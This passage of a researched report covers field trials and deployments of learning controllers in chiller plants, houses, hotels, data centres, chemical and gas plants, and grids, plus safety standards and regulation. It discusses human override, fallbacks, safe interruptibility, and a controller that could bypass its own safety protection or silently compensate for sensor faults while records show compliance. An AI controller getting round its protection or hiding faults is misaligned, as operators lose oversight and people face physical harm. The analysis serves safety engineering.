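Alternating days had the side benefit of exercising the fallback rules every other day, so the rules could not become outdated unnoticed. These scheduled interruptions did not depend on what the learner did, so they gave it no reason to avoid any particular behaviour, which is the concern behind safe interruptibility. But a planned handover is easier than one in the middle of a fault, and Luo and colleagues do not report how often the automatic exits occurred or how well the rules performed afterwards. If the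 results exclude the hours after an exit, the learner's record omits some of its hardest conditions.

### When the limits permit nothing

Some of the limits depended on values the facility managers had picked, and one temperature limit was a nested formula with six other quantities. A limit could look reasonable on its own and still conflict with another.

Suppose two running chillers need a combined water flow of at least 3,000 gallons a minute. One pump can deliver 2,800, and a rule against frequent starts keeps the second pump off for another half hour. If the rule on chiller starts and stops also prevents the controller from switching a chiller off, it has no permitted command. Several times during the trials, the controller filtered out every candidate command in a similar way and sent nothing, and the plant returned to its old rules.

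This is a safe way to fail as long as the fallback does not have to obey the same limits. If it did, it would be stuck too. The engineers traced the conflicts and worked with Trane to relax some of the limits. They also found limits that were too strict by comparing the two controllers' decisions, since the rule-based controller sometimes took actions the learner was not allowed to take.

If the rule-based controller used an action without trouble, that is fair evidence for permitting it. It is weaker evidence for permitting it at any time, because a learning controller may use the action more often or combine it with settings that the rules never produced. Staff will also notice a limit that blocks savings more readily than one that is too loose, so a review prompted by lost savings will tend to loosen the limits. Staff would have to look separately for limits that need tightening.

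### The sensor that read two degrees high

In these plants, each chiller had a sensor for the temperature of the water leaving it, and another sensor measured the water in the shared pipe downstream. The two readings should have nearly matched, but at times a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the shared one, so a chiller set to 45°F produced water that measured 43°F in the pipe. The limit of 45°F applied to the pipe. The learning controller raised the chiller's setting to 47°F, which still met the limit and saved energy by no longer overcooling the water.

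A learning controller can adapt to a sensor error that nobody has noticed, while hand-written rules normally rely on the reading being correct. This is useful because sensor errors are common. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) reports that sensor bias and drift account for more than a quarter of faults in one widespread type of air-supply unit.

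That is also the worry. The two readings show that the sensors disagree, but not which one is wrong.

| Faulty sensor | True water temperature with the chiller set to 45°F | True water temperature with the chiller set to 47°F |
|---|---|---|
| The chiller's, reading 2°F too high | 43°F, colder than necessary | 45°F, at the limit |
| The shared pipe's, reading 2°F too low | 45°F, at the limit | 47°F, 2°F over the limit |

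Both faults produce the same readings. If the shared sensor is the faulty one, the learner's correction breaks the limit even though every record shows compliance. The old setting of 45°F was wasteful in one case but safe in both, because it relied on whichever sensor read higher. Water 2°F too warm would probably do little harm in an office, but the same correction to a pressure limit could burst a pipe.

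A controller can also keep correcting for a sensor fault after it has been repaired. Luo and colleagues saw a sudden jump in the readings when technicians recalibrated some chiller sensors. If a controller kept using 47°F after such a repair, the water would actually be at 47°F until the controller noticed the change or retrained. Successful compensation also hides the fault from the people who should repair it, as Bainbridge warned about automation in general.

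Engineers could keep most of the benefit by having the controller report the apparent error and hold the chiller's setpoint at 45°F until a technician has checked both sensors. This would waste a little energy for a few days, but a person would decide which sensor to trust. That matters more as controllers become better at finding reasons why a limit does not apply.

### A heat pump in an occupied house

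The Trane trials compared learning with fixed rules. Model-predictive control with a model that engineers have fitted by hand is a harder baseline. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested learning against this baseline in one occupied 1920s house in Indiana, heated by a heat pump with electric backup. Each controller ran for about a month and changed the thermostat's setpoint once an hour.

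The learning controller was itself a kind of predictive controller, but it kept adjusting its model of the house and the weight it gave to comfort. It had three main safeguards: it began by imitating the existing controls, a fixed rule blocked any setpoint below 17°C, and it did not deliberately explore.

| | Ordinary thermostat control | Predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
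| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied with the temperature | 7% | 10% | 14% |

The learning controller saved more than the predictive controller in the first row but not in the second, because much of its saving came from keeping the house colder. Neither difference between the two controllers is statistically significant. The predictive controller ran in early 2023 and the learning controller in early 2025, so changes in the house or its occupants could also have affected the comparison.

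The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learning controller. The first report came on the second day, when the house had become cold because imitation had left the controller with almost no weight on temperature. The controller corrected this quickly. The other two reports came in mid-February, when the house was at 18°C, the temperature the occupants had said they preferred for that time. The 17°C floor protected them from dangerous cold, but no limit on the setpoint could have kept the house warm if the heat pump had failed.

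Avoiding exploration also had a drawback. The training records contained mostly constant setpoints, and the controller then ran the house without testing its model. One learned value drifted until the model implied that sunshine cooled the house. The model still behaved reasonably because Mulayim and colleagues had built it around basic equations for heat flow.

Faults in the network and the measuring system interrupted the learning controller five times, for about seven days in total. An outage can also leave commands in the log that never reached the thermostat, and a controller trained on them would misjudge the effects of its commands. An outage would temporarily interrupt an ordinary predictive controller with a fixed model too, but would not corrupt its model. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before training on an hour's data. Even without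 outages, the thermostat often stopped the heating earlier than the controller had planned, which biased the data in a similar way.

Setting up the learning controller in another house would take an estimated six engineer-days, compared with nine for the predictive one. Each engineer-day could cost more than $1,000, which is as much as a typical home would save in several years. Few households could justify paying for either controller at that price, let alone for an engineer to supervise it.

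### Hotel valves in shadow mode

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that learns on a small computer inside a hotel. Every five minutes, it recommends a position for the chilled-water valve on each of 104 cooling units. It has run since September 2026, but only in shadow mode, so its recommendations have never moved a valve.

The safeguards are ready for live control, and none of them learns:

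- A valve command may change by at most 10 percentage points per step.
- A further rule makes the valve hold its position for three steps and ignores changes smaller than 2 points.
- A unit can move from shadow to active status after at least five hours if its predicted rate of violations is below 40%, or if an operator promotes it.
- It returns to shadow status automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%.
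- The system sends commands only to units that a separate registry lists as live.

The limit on changes prevents sudden surges, but fully opening a closed valve takes at least ten steps, spread over 45 minutes. That could be slow for a hotel room on a hot afternoon, and much too slow for a server hall. The thresholds for promotion and demotion also look loose. This may be because the existing controls often miss their comfort targets. One simulated unit that followed past operation missed them 57% of the time. Even so, five hours covers only 60 decisions, which could all fall on one mild night.

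Ali and colleagues first trained the controller in a simulator built from the hotel's records. This failed because, on some units, the simulator reproduced a correlation in the records instead of the valve's cooling effect. The old controls open a valve when a room is hot, so open valves and hot rooms occur together in the records. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use tended to fall when the valve opened, although the real data showed the opposite.

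The second version has no simulator, so it learns from the hotel's recorded operation at 2 a.m. each day, with a penalty for moving away from the original policy's commands. If the penalty were measured from the previous night's policy instead, changes of one percentage point a night could add up to 28 points in four weeks. The system tests each new policy on Sunday data kept out of training, and staff can restore the old policy by copying a file. In a replay of 60 days of data, a version without the extra restraints drifted 49 to 90 points from the existing controls.

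Shadow operation has already exposed some problems. The policy tended to jump between extreme valve positions on fan-coil units, a type it had not trained on. Fans were off in 23% of these units' control cycles, although the historical data had shown them as always on. Tests also caught an error in which 78 of the 104 units showed as active while the system was sending them no commands. In live operation, a mislabelled status could lead staff to switch off the wrong controller during a fault or assume that the fallback was already running.

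Ali and colleagues do not claim any real savings or improvement in comfort. They plan a live pilot on alternate days, much like the Trane trials, with automatic demotion. They calculate that about four weeks would be enough to measure a 10% saving to within roughly 5 percentage points, at 68% confidence. A 5% saving would take about four months to measure with the same relative precision.

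## Reports from controllers in routine operation

A controller that runs for years should eventually meet faults that a three-month trial misses, so its operating record could provide evidence that no trial can. But most public accounts of such controllers come from the companies that own or sell them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, evidence of a real deployment should document what the learner controlled, how it reached production, which guardrails and fallbacks it had, and how its effects were measured. The survey's table of confirmed deployments has only one entry for the control of building or industrial equipment, the Trane trials, which it labels a field trial.

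### Google's cooling system, from advice to control

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out themselves. According to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the operators learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work.

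By August 2018 the system was directly controlling cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how possible commands would affect energy use, and the software sent the command with the lowest predicted use among those that met its safety constraints.

The operators had complained about their workload, but that doesn't show their checks were unnecessary. Under direct control, no person reviewed each command before it took effect, so other safeguards had to compensate. Gamble and Gao list eight but describe several in only a phrase, so readers must partly infer which failure each one addresses.

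- **Uncertainty estimation.** The controller discards actions in which it has low confidence. This guards against unfamiliar commands that look good only because the model has little data about them.
- **Two-layer verification.** The cloud software checks each command against the operators' list of constraints, and the local control system checks it again against its own. The second check can catch a software fault in the cloud or a gap in the first list.
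- **Constant communication.** The cloud software and the plant stay in continuous contact. Without this, a plant that had lost its connection could keep running on settings chosen for conditions that had since changed.
- **Continuous monitoring.** The system watches for violations of the safety constraints, which can occur even after a command has passed every check.
- **Automatic failover.** If the controller violates a constraint, the plant switches to a "neutral state". This covers the case in which no operator notices in time.
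- **Smooth transfer.** The switch happens gradually, which prevents a sudden jump in valve positions or fan speeds at handover.
- **Backup rules.** The conventional rules stay installed, so there is something to hand control to.
- **Human override.** Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands take precedence. This is the only one of the eight that can respond to a problem nobody listed in advance.

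Some of these eight mechanisms depend on each other. An automatic exit from AI control works only if monitoring, failover, smooth transfer and the backup rules all work. If each worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, the exit would work about 96% of the time. Human override also depends on smooth transfer and the backup rules. Gamble and Gao do not report how often any of the mechanisms were used.

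### From 12% to 30%

Google measured performance as electricity used per ton of cooling. The improvement over the period before AI control grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later.

Google's figure comes from a comparison with the past, so, as on the Chinese server floors, it may also reflect changes in weather, load or equipment. The Trane trials, which alternated the controllers, found lower savings of 9% and 13%. Those trials took place at different plants, so they do not show that Google's figure is inflated, but their method gives a stronger comparison.

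Gamble and Gao attribute the growth in performance to more data. Their chart shows the number of training examples rising from about 12 million to over 80 million as performance improved. But any software fixes made over the same period could also have improved performance, and Luo and colleagues could not separate these causes in their own trial. The chart also labels the performance line a trailing twelve-month figure, although the system had been in direct control for only nine months. The early averages must therefore have covered a shorter period or included months before direct control began.

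Electricity per ton of cooling is also an imperfect measure of savings. A plant that delivers 1,000 tons of cooling with 600 kW uses 0.60 kW per ton. If it overcools the building and delivers 1,200 tons with 660 kW, it uses 8% less electricity per ton (0.55 kW) but 10% more in total. Nothing suggests that Google's system did this, but the post doesn't give the figures for total electricity use that would rule it out.

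Google kept the controller within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The post does not specify how narrow the range was. Each widening would be a new experiment, much like the step from four cooling units to a whole server room.

Luo and colleagues' 2022 paper describes this kind of controller in more detail, but it covers the Trane trials, not Google's own data centres.

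### Whether it was reinforcement learning

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was not predictive control. Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning". They describe a method that uses a model to predict the results of possible commands and a search to pick the best one, which could be either reinforcement learning or predictive control.

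Luo and colleagues, however, call their own controller reinforcement learning and present it as a modified version of Google's. The survey also uses the label inconsistently. It describes the Trane work as building on "earlier reinforcement learning for Google data-center cooling" a page before the passage that does not apply the label.

Google's system probably qualifies under a broad definition that includes learning from records of past actions, since it kept improving its predictions with new operating data. For safety, it matters more whether the controller ever sent a command in order to learn from the result. Luo and colleagues' controller did so in 5% of its decisions. Gamble and Gao do not say whether Google's did, and if it never explored, its record provides no evidence about safe exploration.

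### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A learning controller supplied by Yokogawa, an industrial automation company, has run part of one distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant during the first trial, and ENEOS Materials owns it now.

Before the trial, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article sponsored by Yokogawa. They had to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Conventional automation had not managed this, partly because rain or snow could change the air temperature suddenly. The learning controller sets the two valves directly.

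Yokogawa (2022) describes how engineers introduced the controller at the plant. They built a simulator of the process and trained the learning algorithm in it. They then checked the trained controller against past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. Next they gave it live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the team went back to training.

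Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Once the controller had direct control, fixed rules limited its commands, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations) stayed active. Operators could stop the controller and return to conventional control.

The first trial ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports that nobody took manual control and that every product met its specification. But in an interview in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff describes receiving several phone calls during the trial from operators asking if it was OK to stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, and they were nervous.

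The interview does not record the answers. The calls show that operators may have considered taking over even when no takeover occurred, and suggest that some thought they needed permission. Waiting apparently did no harm in this case, but in a faster process a phone call could use up the time available for an override.

### Four years of use and a 40% saving

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control and coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year. The 40% is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, according to a footnote. If that was a quarter of the column's steam, for example, the saving would be 10% of the total. Yokogawa does not publish the share or the tonnage.

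The published accounts also seem to disagree about which controller produced this record. The 2023 announcement says that the same AI model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's interview article says that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns, or if the old version still worked when the new one replaced it. This matters because the old version's record does not automatically apply to the new one.

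Sakura said that by 2026 the system had operated for more than four years without model-related problems. If such problems occurred independently at a constant rate, four years without one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 16 months. The term "model-related" could also exclude many problems, such as the network and measurement faults that interrupted the learning controller in the Indiana house.

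Manual control may be a weaker fallback now than it was in 2022. Under conventional control, operators adjusted these two valves by hand every 15 minutes. Those who have joined since 2022 may never have done this for a full shift, and the others have probably had little practice since then. None of the accounts mentions regular manual sessions. The plant's staff told Yokogawa that they had no worries because they could stop the AI, but that depends on operators still being able to control the valves by hand.

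### A larger plant with less published detail

Yokogawa has since used the same family of algorithms at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learning agents jointly control the removal of acid gases. A chemical called an amine absorbs these gases, hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. Steam then drives them out of the amine so that the plant can reuse it. Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, so a serious mistake could do far more harm here than in an office chiller plant.

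Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated them, and then connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions would apply. In early results, the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and around 5% less electricity. The detailed evaluation was still under way.

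The announcement does not give the purity of the treated gas. Using less amine is an improvement only if the gas still meets its specification by a comfortable margin. The announcement also reports a "significant decrease" in manual intervention by operators but does not quantify it. Operators may be intervening less because the process needs less correction, or because they trust the system more or watch it less closely.

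### Advice for coal-fired boilers

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system deployed in four large Chinese coal plants. The system only gives advice. It recommends settings for the valves, fans and coal mills that control combustion, and operators decide whether to follow them. The screen shows each current setting above the recommended one and marks large differences in red and medium ones in yellow.

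The team used offline RL with one to two years of records from each generating unit. They trained a neural network on these records to simulate the boiler, then trained the controller on a mixture of real and simulated data. To limit the damage from simulator errors, the program discarded predictions that changed a lot when it slightly altered the inputs. It also reduced the reward for simulated situations that were rare in the records. The team included limits on pressure, temperature and other quantities in the training through Lagrangian relaxation, which does not strictly enforce them. The operator therefore serves as the safety filter and can override the controller by ignoring its advice.

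The published tests lasted one to two hours each. Operators followed the recommendations, and the team recorded how combustion efficiency changed from its starting value. The largest gain was 0.65 percentage points, from 93.34% to 93.99%. The team estimates that a lasting gain of half a percentage point would save a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

These gains are the maximum increases during each test, so they are larger than the average effect. If efficiency fluctuated randomly by about 0.2 points around a constant average, the highest of 60 independent readings would exceed the starting value by 0.46 points on average, even if nobody changed a setting. Other measurements suggest that some of the improvement was real. In the best test, for example, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1°C, so less heat was escaping up the chimney.

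The bigger uncertainty is how often operators followed the system's advice in routine operation after the tests, and how much coal the plants saved over a year. Zhan and colleagues report neither, though they do report that the four systems passed acceptance checks by industry experts. The system recommends 30 to 50 settings, and Google's operators had found a recommendation system too laborious to follow. The controller that Zhan and colleagues later tested in Chinese server rooms sent its own commands, which avoided that workload but removed the operator's check.

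### Gas turbines

A gas turbine's settings trade off output, emissions and flame stability. Unstable combustion causes pressure oscillations that can damage the machine. Engineers traditionally retune the settings by hand as the seasons change.

Siemens was installing a learning system for gas turbines at a customer in Asia in early 2017, according to idw's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). A later version runs on five turbines at the Jebel Ali power station in Dubai. In Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines*, a senior vice president of Siemens Energy says that one turbine would have needed about 100 years of operation to supply the data that reinforcement learning normally required at the time. The company therefore developed a method that learns from a limited set of recorded data. The article reports that the upgrade raised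 output by up to 3.5 MW per turbine and cut nitrogen oxide emissions by up to 10%.

The extra power probably comes from a function based on a physical model rather than from reinforcement learning. Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner* describes two separate functions. In one, a learned policy continuously adjusts the fuel distribution and the outlet temperature to control emissions and combustion stability. The other uses a physical model to estimate the temperature at the turbine's inlet, which is too hot to measure directly, and raises that temperature to recover output lost through ageing. An article that credits the whole upgrade to AI can therefore overstate what the learned policy contributes.

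Running a turbine hotter can also cause irreversible wear that shortens the life of its parts. Siemens Energy says its tuning reduces both wear and emissions, but gives no figures for wear. Neither account explains how an operator would switch off the learned policy or how often anyone has done so.

GE sells a competing product that uses machine learning, though not necessarily reinforcement learning. According to GE Vernova's *The Benefit of AI/ML Solutions for Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Efficiency*, it adjusts the turbine every two seconds, and the turbine's safety-critical programming can limit these adjustments. No person could approve commands that often, so that programming has to stop any bad ones. GE Digital (2022) reported fuel savings of 0.5% to 1%.

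### Voltage control in Jiangsu

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes the case with the largest potential for harm, a prototype in the control centre of the provincial grid company in Jiangsu, China. The prototype is designed to keep voltages within range and reduce transmission losses without overloading any line. Every five minutes, it exchanges data with the system that operators use to manage the grid. Its reinforcement learning agents were trained offline first, then periodically online.

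The prototype is in a real control centre, but the results come from numerical studies on snapshots of the actual grid. These studies can show what the agent would command and what a power-flow calculation predicts. They are closer to shadow-mode tests than to a record of how the grid responded, and they do not establish that the agent operated equipment without an operator's approval.

The agent chooses an action in less than 20 milliseconds, but it makes a decision only every five minutes. Its speed would help little in a cascade like the one in Spain, which would most likely have begun and ended between two decisions.

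### What the companies do not publish

| System | Reported result | Compared with | Overrides and automatic exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | About 30% less electricity per ton of cooling | The period before AI control | Not published |
| Yokkaichi column | 40% less steam | Steam used for level control under manual operation | No manual takeover in the 35-day trial; not published since |
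| Fadhili gas plant | 10–15% less amine and steam | Not stated | Not published |
| Chinese coal boilers | Up to 0.65 points higher efficiency | The start of the same test | Operators made every change themselves |
| Jebel Ali turbines | Up to 3.5 MW more each, up to 10% less nitrogen oxides | Not stated | Not published |

None of these accounts reports how often or by how much readings crossed a safety limit. None describes a serious fault during AI control or a site that stopped using the system.

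Industrial suppliers mention no faults in their announcements, but they probably leave out small ones, since the detailed accounts of the Trane trials, the Indiana house and the hotel system all include some. The suppliers may also engineer their systems better than those three were.

Selective publication can mislead even when every published statement is true. Suppose ten plants install a controller, and each has a 10% chance per year of a fault that makes the owner switch it off without reporting it. After four years, an average of between six and seven controllers would still be running. Their owners could each truthfully report four years without a serious problem, and a reader who saw only those reports would estimate a fault rate of zero.

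Reported savings have the same problem. If 20 plants each saved 5%, and measurement errors typically shifted the result by ten percentage points either way, the highest reported saving would average about 24%. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, carefully measured gains over established methods are typically 1–2%. Most of its cases come from online businesses with well-tuned systems, and a pair of valves that people used to adjust by hand may well leave more room for improvement. Still, a reported saving of 30% or 40% needs better evidence than a comparison with past performance.

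Abandoned projects are especially hard to identify because companies rarely announce that a project has stalled or failed. In 2017 Siemens planned extensive tests of its tuner on its largest class of turbine, the H class, but the published results from Dubai concern an older model. The staff at Yokkaichi hoped to extend their controller to the next stage of rubber production, but the 2026 account still describes a single column. Either plan may have succeeded, stalled or failed.

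Owners also choose which processes to automate first. Su and colleagues recommend testing in individual buildings because a failure there poses less risk to the wider system. Sakura's team chose a process with useful data and a clear benefit. These choices are sensible, but they mean that incident-free records come disproportionately from equipment that tolerates mistakes.

The reports of nervous operators phoning to ask whether they can stop the controller, and of savings given up for safety, deserve more trust than the rest because a supplier has little reason to invent the calls or admit the lost savings. Continued use is also evidence, since ENEOS Materials would probably not have kept a controller for four years if it caused frequent trouble. But an owner judges a controller by the problems seen so far, and one with a 1% chance per year of wrecking the column would have about a 96% chance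 of running for four years without doing so.

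## What safety standards and regulators require

Process engineers dealt with rare, catastrophic failures long before learning controllers existed. They installed protection that works separately from the controller, so that the plant can survive the controller's worst mistakes, and they did this without waiting for the controller to build up a good record.

### A separate system with one job

This protection is usually a safety instrumented system, which consists of a sensor, a logic unit and a final device, often a shut-off valve. Suppose a chemical reactor may burst at 10 bar. A pressure sensor used only for this protection sends its reading to a small dedicated computer. At 8 bar, the computer cuts the power that holds open a valve on the feed line. A spring then closes the valve, as it would in a power failure.

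Unlike a software safety filter, which corrects a command and lets the plant carry on, this system ignores the commands and stops the process.

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and its standard IEC 61511 applies IEC 61508 to the process industry. *Basics of Functional Safety in Process Industry* (Grote, 2011) lists related standards for nuclear plants, railways, furnaces and machines.

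The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) includes requirements for preventing failures with a common cause. Suppose two protective layers each fail one time in 100. If they are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if they share a sensor that fails one time in 1,000, both fail at least one time in 1,000.

The standard also limits how far engineers may rely on an ordinary control system. Unless the system itself meets the safety standard, they must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years) on average. If they count it as a protective layer, they may assume that it reduces risk by a factor of about ten at most. The same limits apply to a learning controller without safety certification, however good its record.

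### Integrity levels and the arithmetic of risk

A demand is an occasion on which the plant needs its protection to act. The standards grade protection by its average probability of failure on demand, using four safety integrity levels:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
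| 4 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

The basic calculation is

dangerous events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

If the old controller lets the reactor reach 8 bar once a year and the protection fails one time in 1,000, a hazardous event occurs on average once every 1,000 years. If a learning controller runs the reactor closer to its limit and lets it reach 8 bar ten times a year, a hazardous event occurs on average once every 100 years, even though the safety system is unchanged.

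ABB, which supplies such systems, says design starts from the tolerable risk for a given hazard. An owner who accepts one event in 1,000 years would now need protection that fails only once in 10,000 demands. Reducing the number of demands may be cheaper. For example, after every trip, the fallback controller could run the plant until someone has found the cause.

The tenfold increase assumes that each demand has its own 1-in-1,000 chance of failure, as with a valve that occasionally sticks. With hidden faults, the risk rises less than tenfold. Suppose a valve seizes once in 500 years on average and stays stuck until staff find the fault in a yearly test. It is then out of order for about half a year in every 500, which is also one in 1,000. But it can't cause more than about one accident in 500 years, however many demands the controller makes. When demands come more than once a year, the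 standards switch to a different measure, dangerous failures per hour.

If staff in this example tested the valve every two years instead, a hidden fault would last twice as long on average, doubling the probability of failure on demand. IEC (2016), the second edition of the process standard, links these tests to the required integrity level.

All these calculations assume that the controller cannot affect the protection. It might do so by switching on a maintenance bypass, raising the trip limit or recalibrating a shared sensor. If it disabled the protection before one in ten demands, a plant with ten demands a year could expect about one dangerous event a year. The calculations are useless if the controller can affect the protection, because engineers have no test record from which to estimate how often it would do so, and that rate could change whenever the controller retrains.

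The remedy is to prevent the controller from affecting the safety system. The safety system can report its status to the controller but should accept no commands from it, and bypassing the safety system should require a physical key.

### Advice from the cyber agencies

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led the work, joined by the NSA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

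The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They are less strict about smaller predictive models, and their examples of AI in industrial plants include lightweight, pre-trained models on local controllers that help to maintain a known safe state. They place language models mainly in business networks, where the models work on data exported from the plant.

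CISA and its partners advise owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI changes the control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to trigger human intervention.

The guidance is unclear on whether a person must approve every command, an approach Google's operators found too laborious. An owner could read "limit" as permitting automatic control within a narrow range while staff watch. The agencies do not specify how quickly those staff must be able to respond.

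The advice on fallback is clearer:

- Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.
- Owners should set thresholds in advance at which the plant stops using the AI.
- Safety procedures and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.
- Contracts with suppliers should let the operator disable AI features.
- Staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check AI output by other means, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

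The controllers at the Trane sites already met the first two of these. The advice on skills addresses a real problem, given the evidence on how people supervise automation, but the agencies set no minimum amount of practice.

The agencies prefer a network design that lets data flow out of the plant without giving the AI permanent access back in. This design works for a program that predicts when a generator will need repair, which is the agencies' worked example. A cloud controller that sends new setpoints every five minutes needs inbound access, so its owner has to guard that connection and check what comes through it.

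### What grid bodies have added

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the continent's grid, including the CIP standards on cyber and physical security. A post on Energy Central, an industry forum, points out that almost all of the CIP standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. Utilities must still meet them when they connect AI to systems that monitor or control the grid.

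In July, *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) presented the results of NERC's review of the standards against emerging risks, including AI. In a survey with 88 responses, attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 security risks, well below obsolete equipment and the use of drones as weapons. None of the recommended changes to the standards is specific to AI. The changes include stronger login checks for remote access, better protection of communications and faster work on a standard for cloud services, which could matter for controllers that run in the cloud.

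That low ranking is weak evidence that AI controllers are safe. The question was about attacks on AI tools, so it left out bad decisions that a controller makes without being attacked. Utilities may also rank the risk low because few of them let AI control anything important.

Texas RE, which oversees reliability standards in Texas, rates AI as a moderate risk. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Texas RE, Dziho (2026) describes AI as a tool, not a replacement for engineers or operators. Dziho advises having people review AI's recommendations and fitting AI into the existing NERC rules.

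One of Dziho's teaching examples shows why review matters. A model had to identify which connection points in a small network were under voltage stress. It classified 84% of the points correctly but missed five of the 21 stressed ones, so an operator who checked only the points it flagged would have overlooked those five. The test used a single snapshot of the network with no equipment failures, so it was easier than real operation.

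Existing rules can miss changes to AI systems. CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes, requires utilities to compare critical systems with a recorded baseline. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier's model update can alter a tool's behaviour without changing that baseline, so the utility's change process may miss it. Ampyx sells advice on such problems, but the concern is sound. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day. A utility that did the same could change its controller's policy 365 times in a year without recording a change under a rule that tracks software versions and network ports.

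### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its main safety duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III list of these systems includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Act's 2024 definition, a safety component performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails.

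An energy-saving controller may not fall into this category. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A controller that sets chilled-water temperatures to save electricity is not designed to protect anything, although its failure could ruin servers. An AI-based safety filter fits the description much better, so the Act could impose stricter requirements for the filter than for the controller it restrains.

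Chemical plants are not in this category. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as some pressure equipment, can be high-risk under a separate category.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, guard against trusting its output too much, and ignore or reverse its decisions. They also need a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

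The requirement for authority addresses a problem at Yokkaichi, where nervous operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. The stop button is harder to provide on infrastructure that has to keep running, because halting the software puts a data centre or a grid in a safe state only if a fallback controller takes over at once.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them just before that date. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the dates are now:

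- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before the duties begin, according to Dansk Standard's *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Under the Act's grace period, a system on the market before the deadline generally has to comply only after a significant change to its design. Owners of learning controllers will need to know whether retraining counts as such a change.

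### Whether a fixed layer can contain an unpredictable controller

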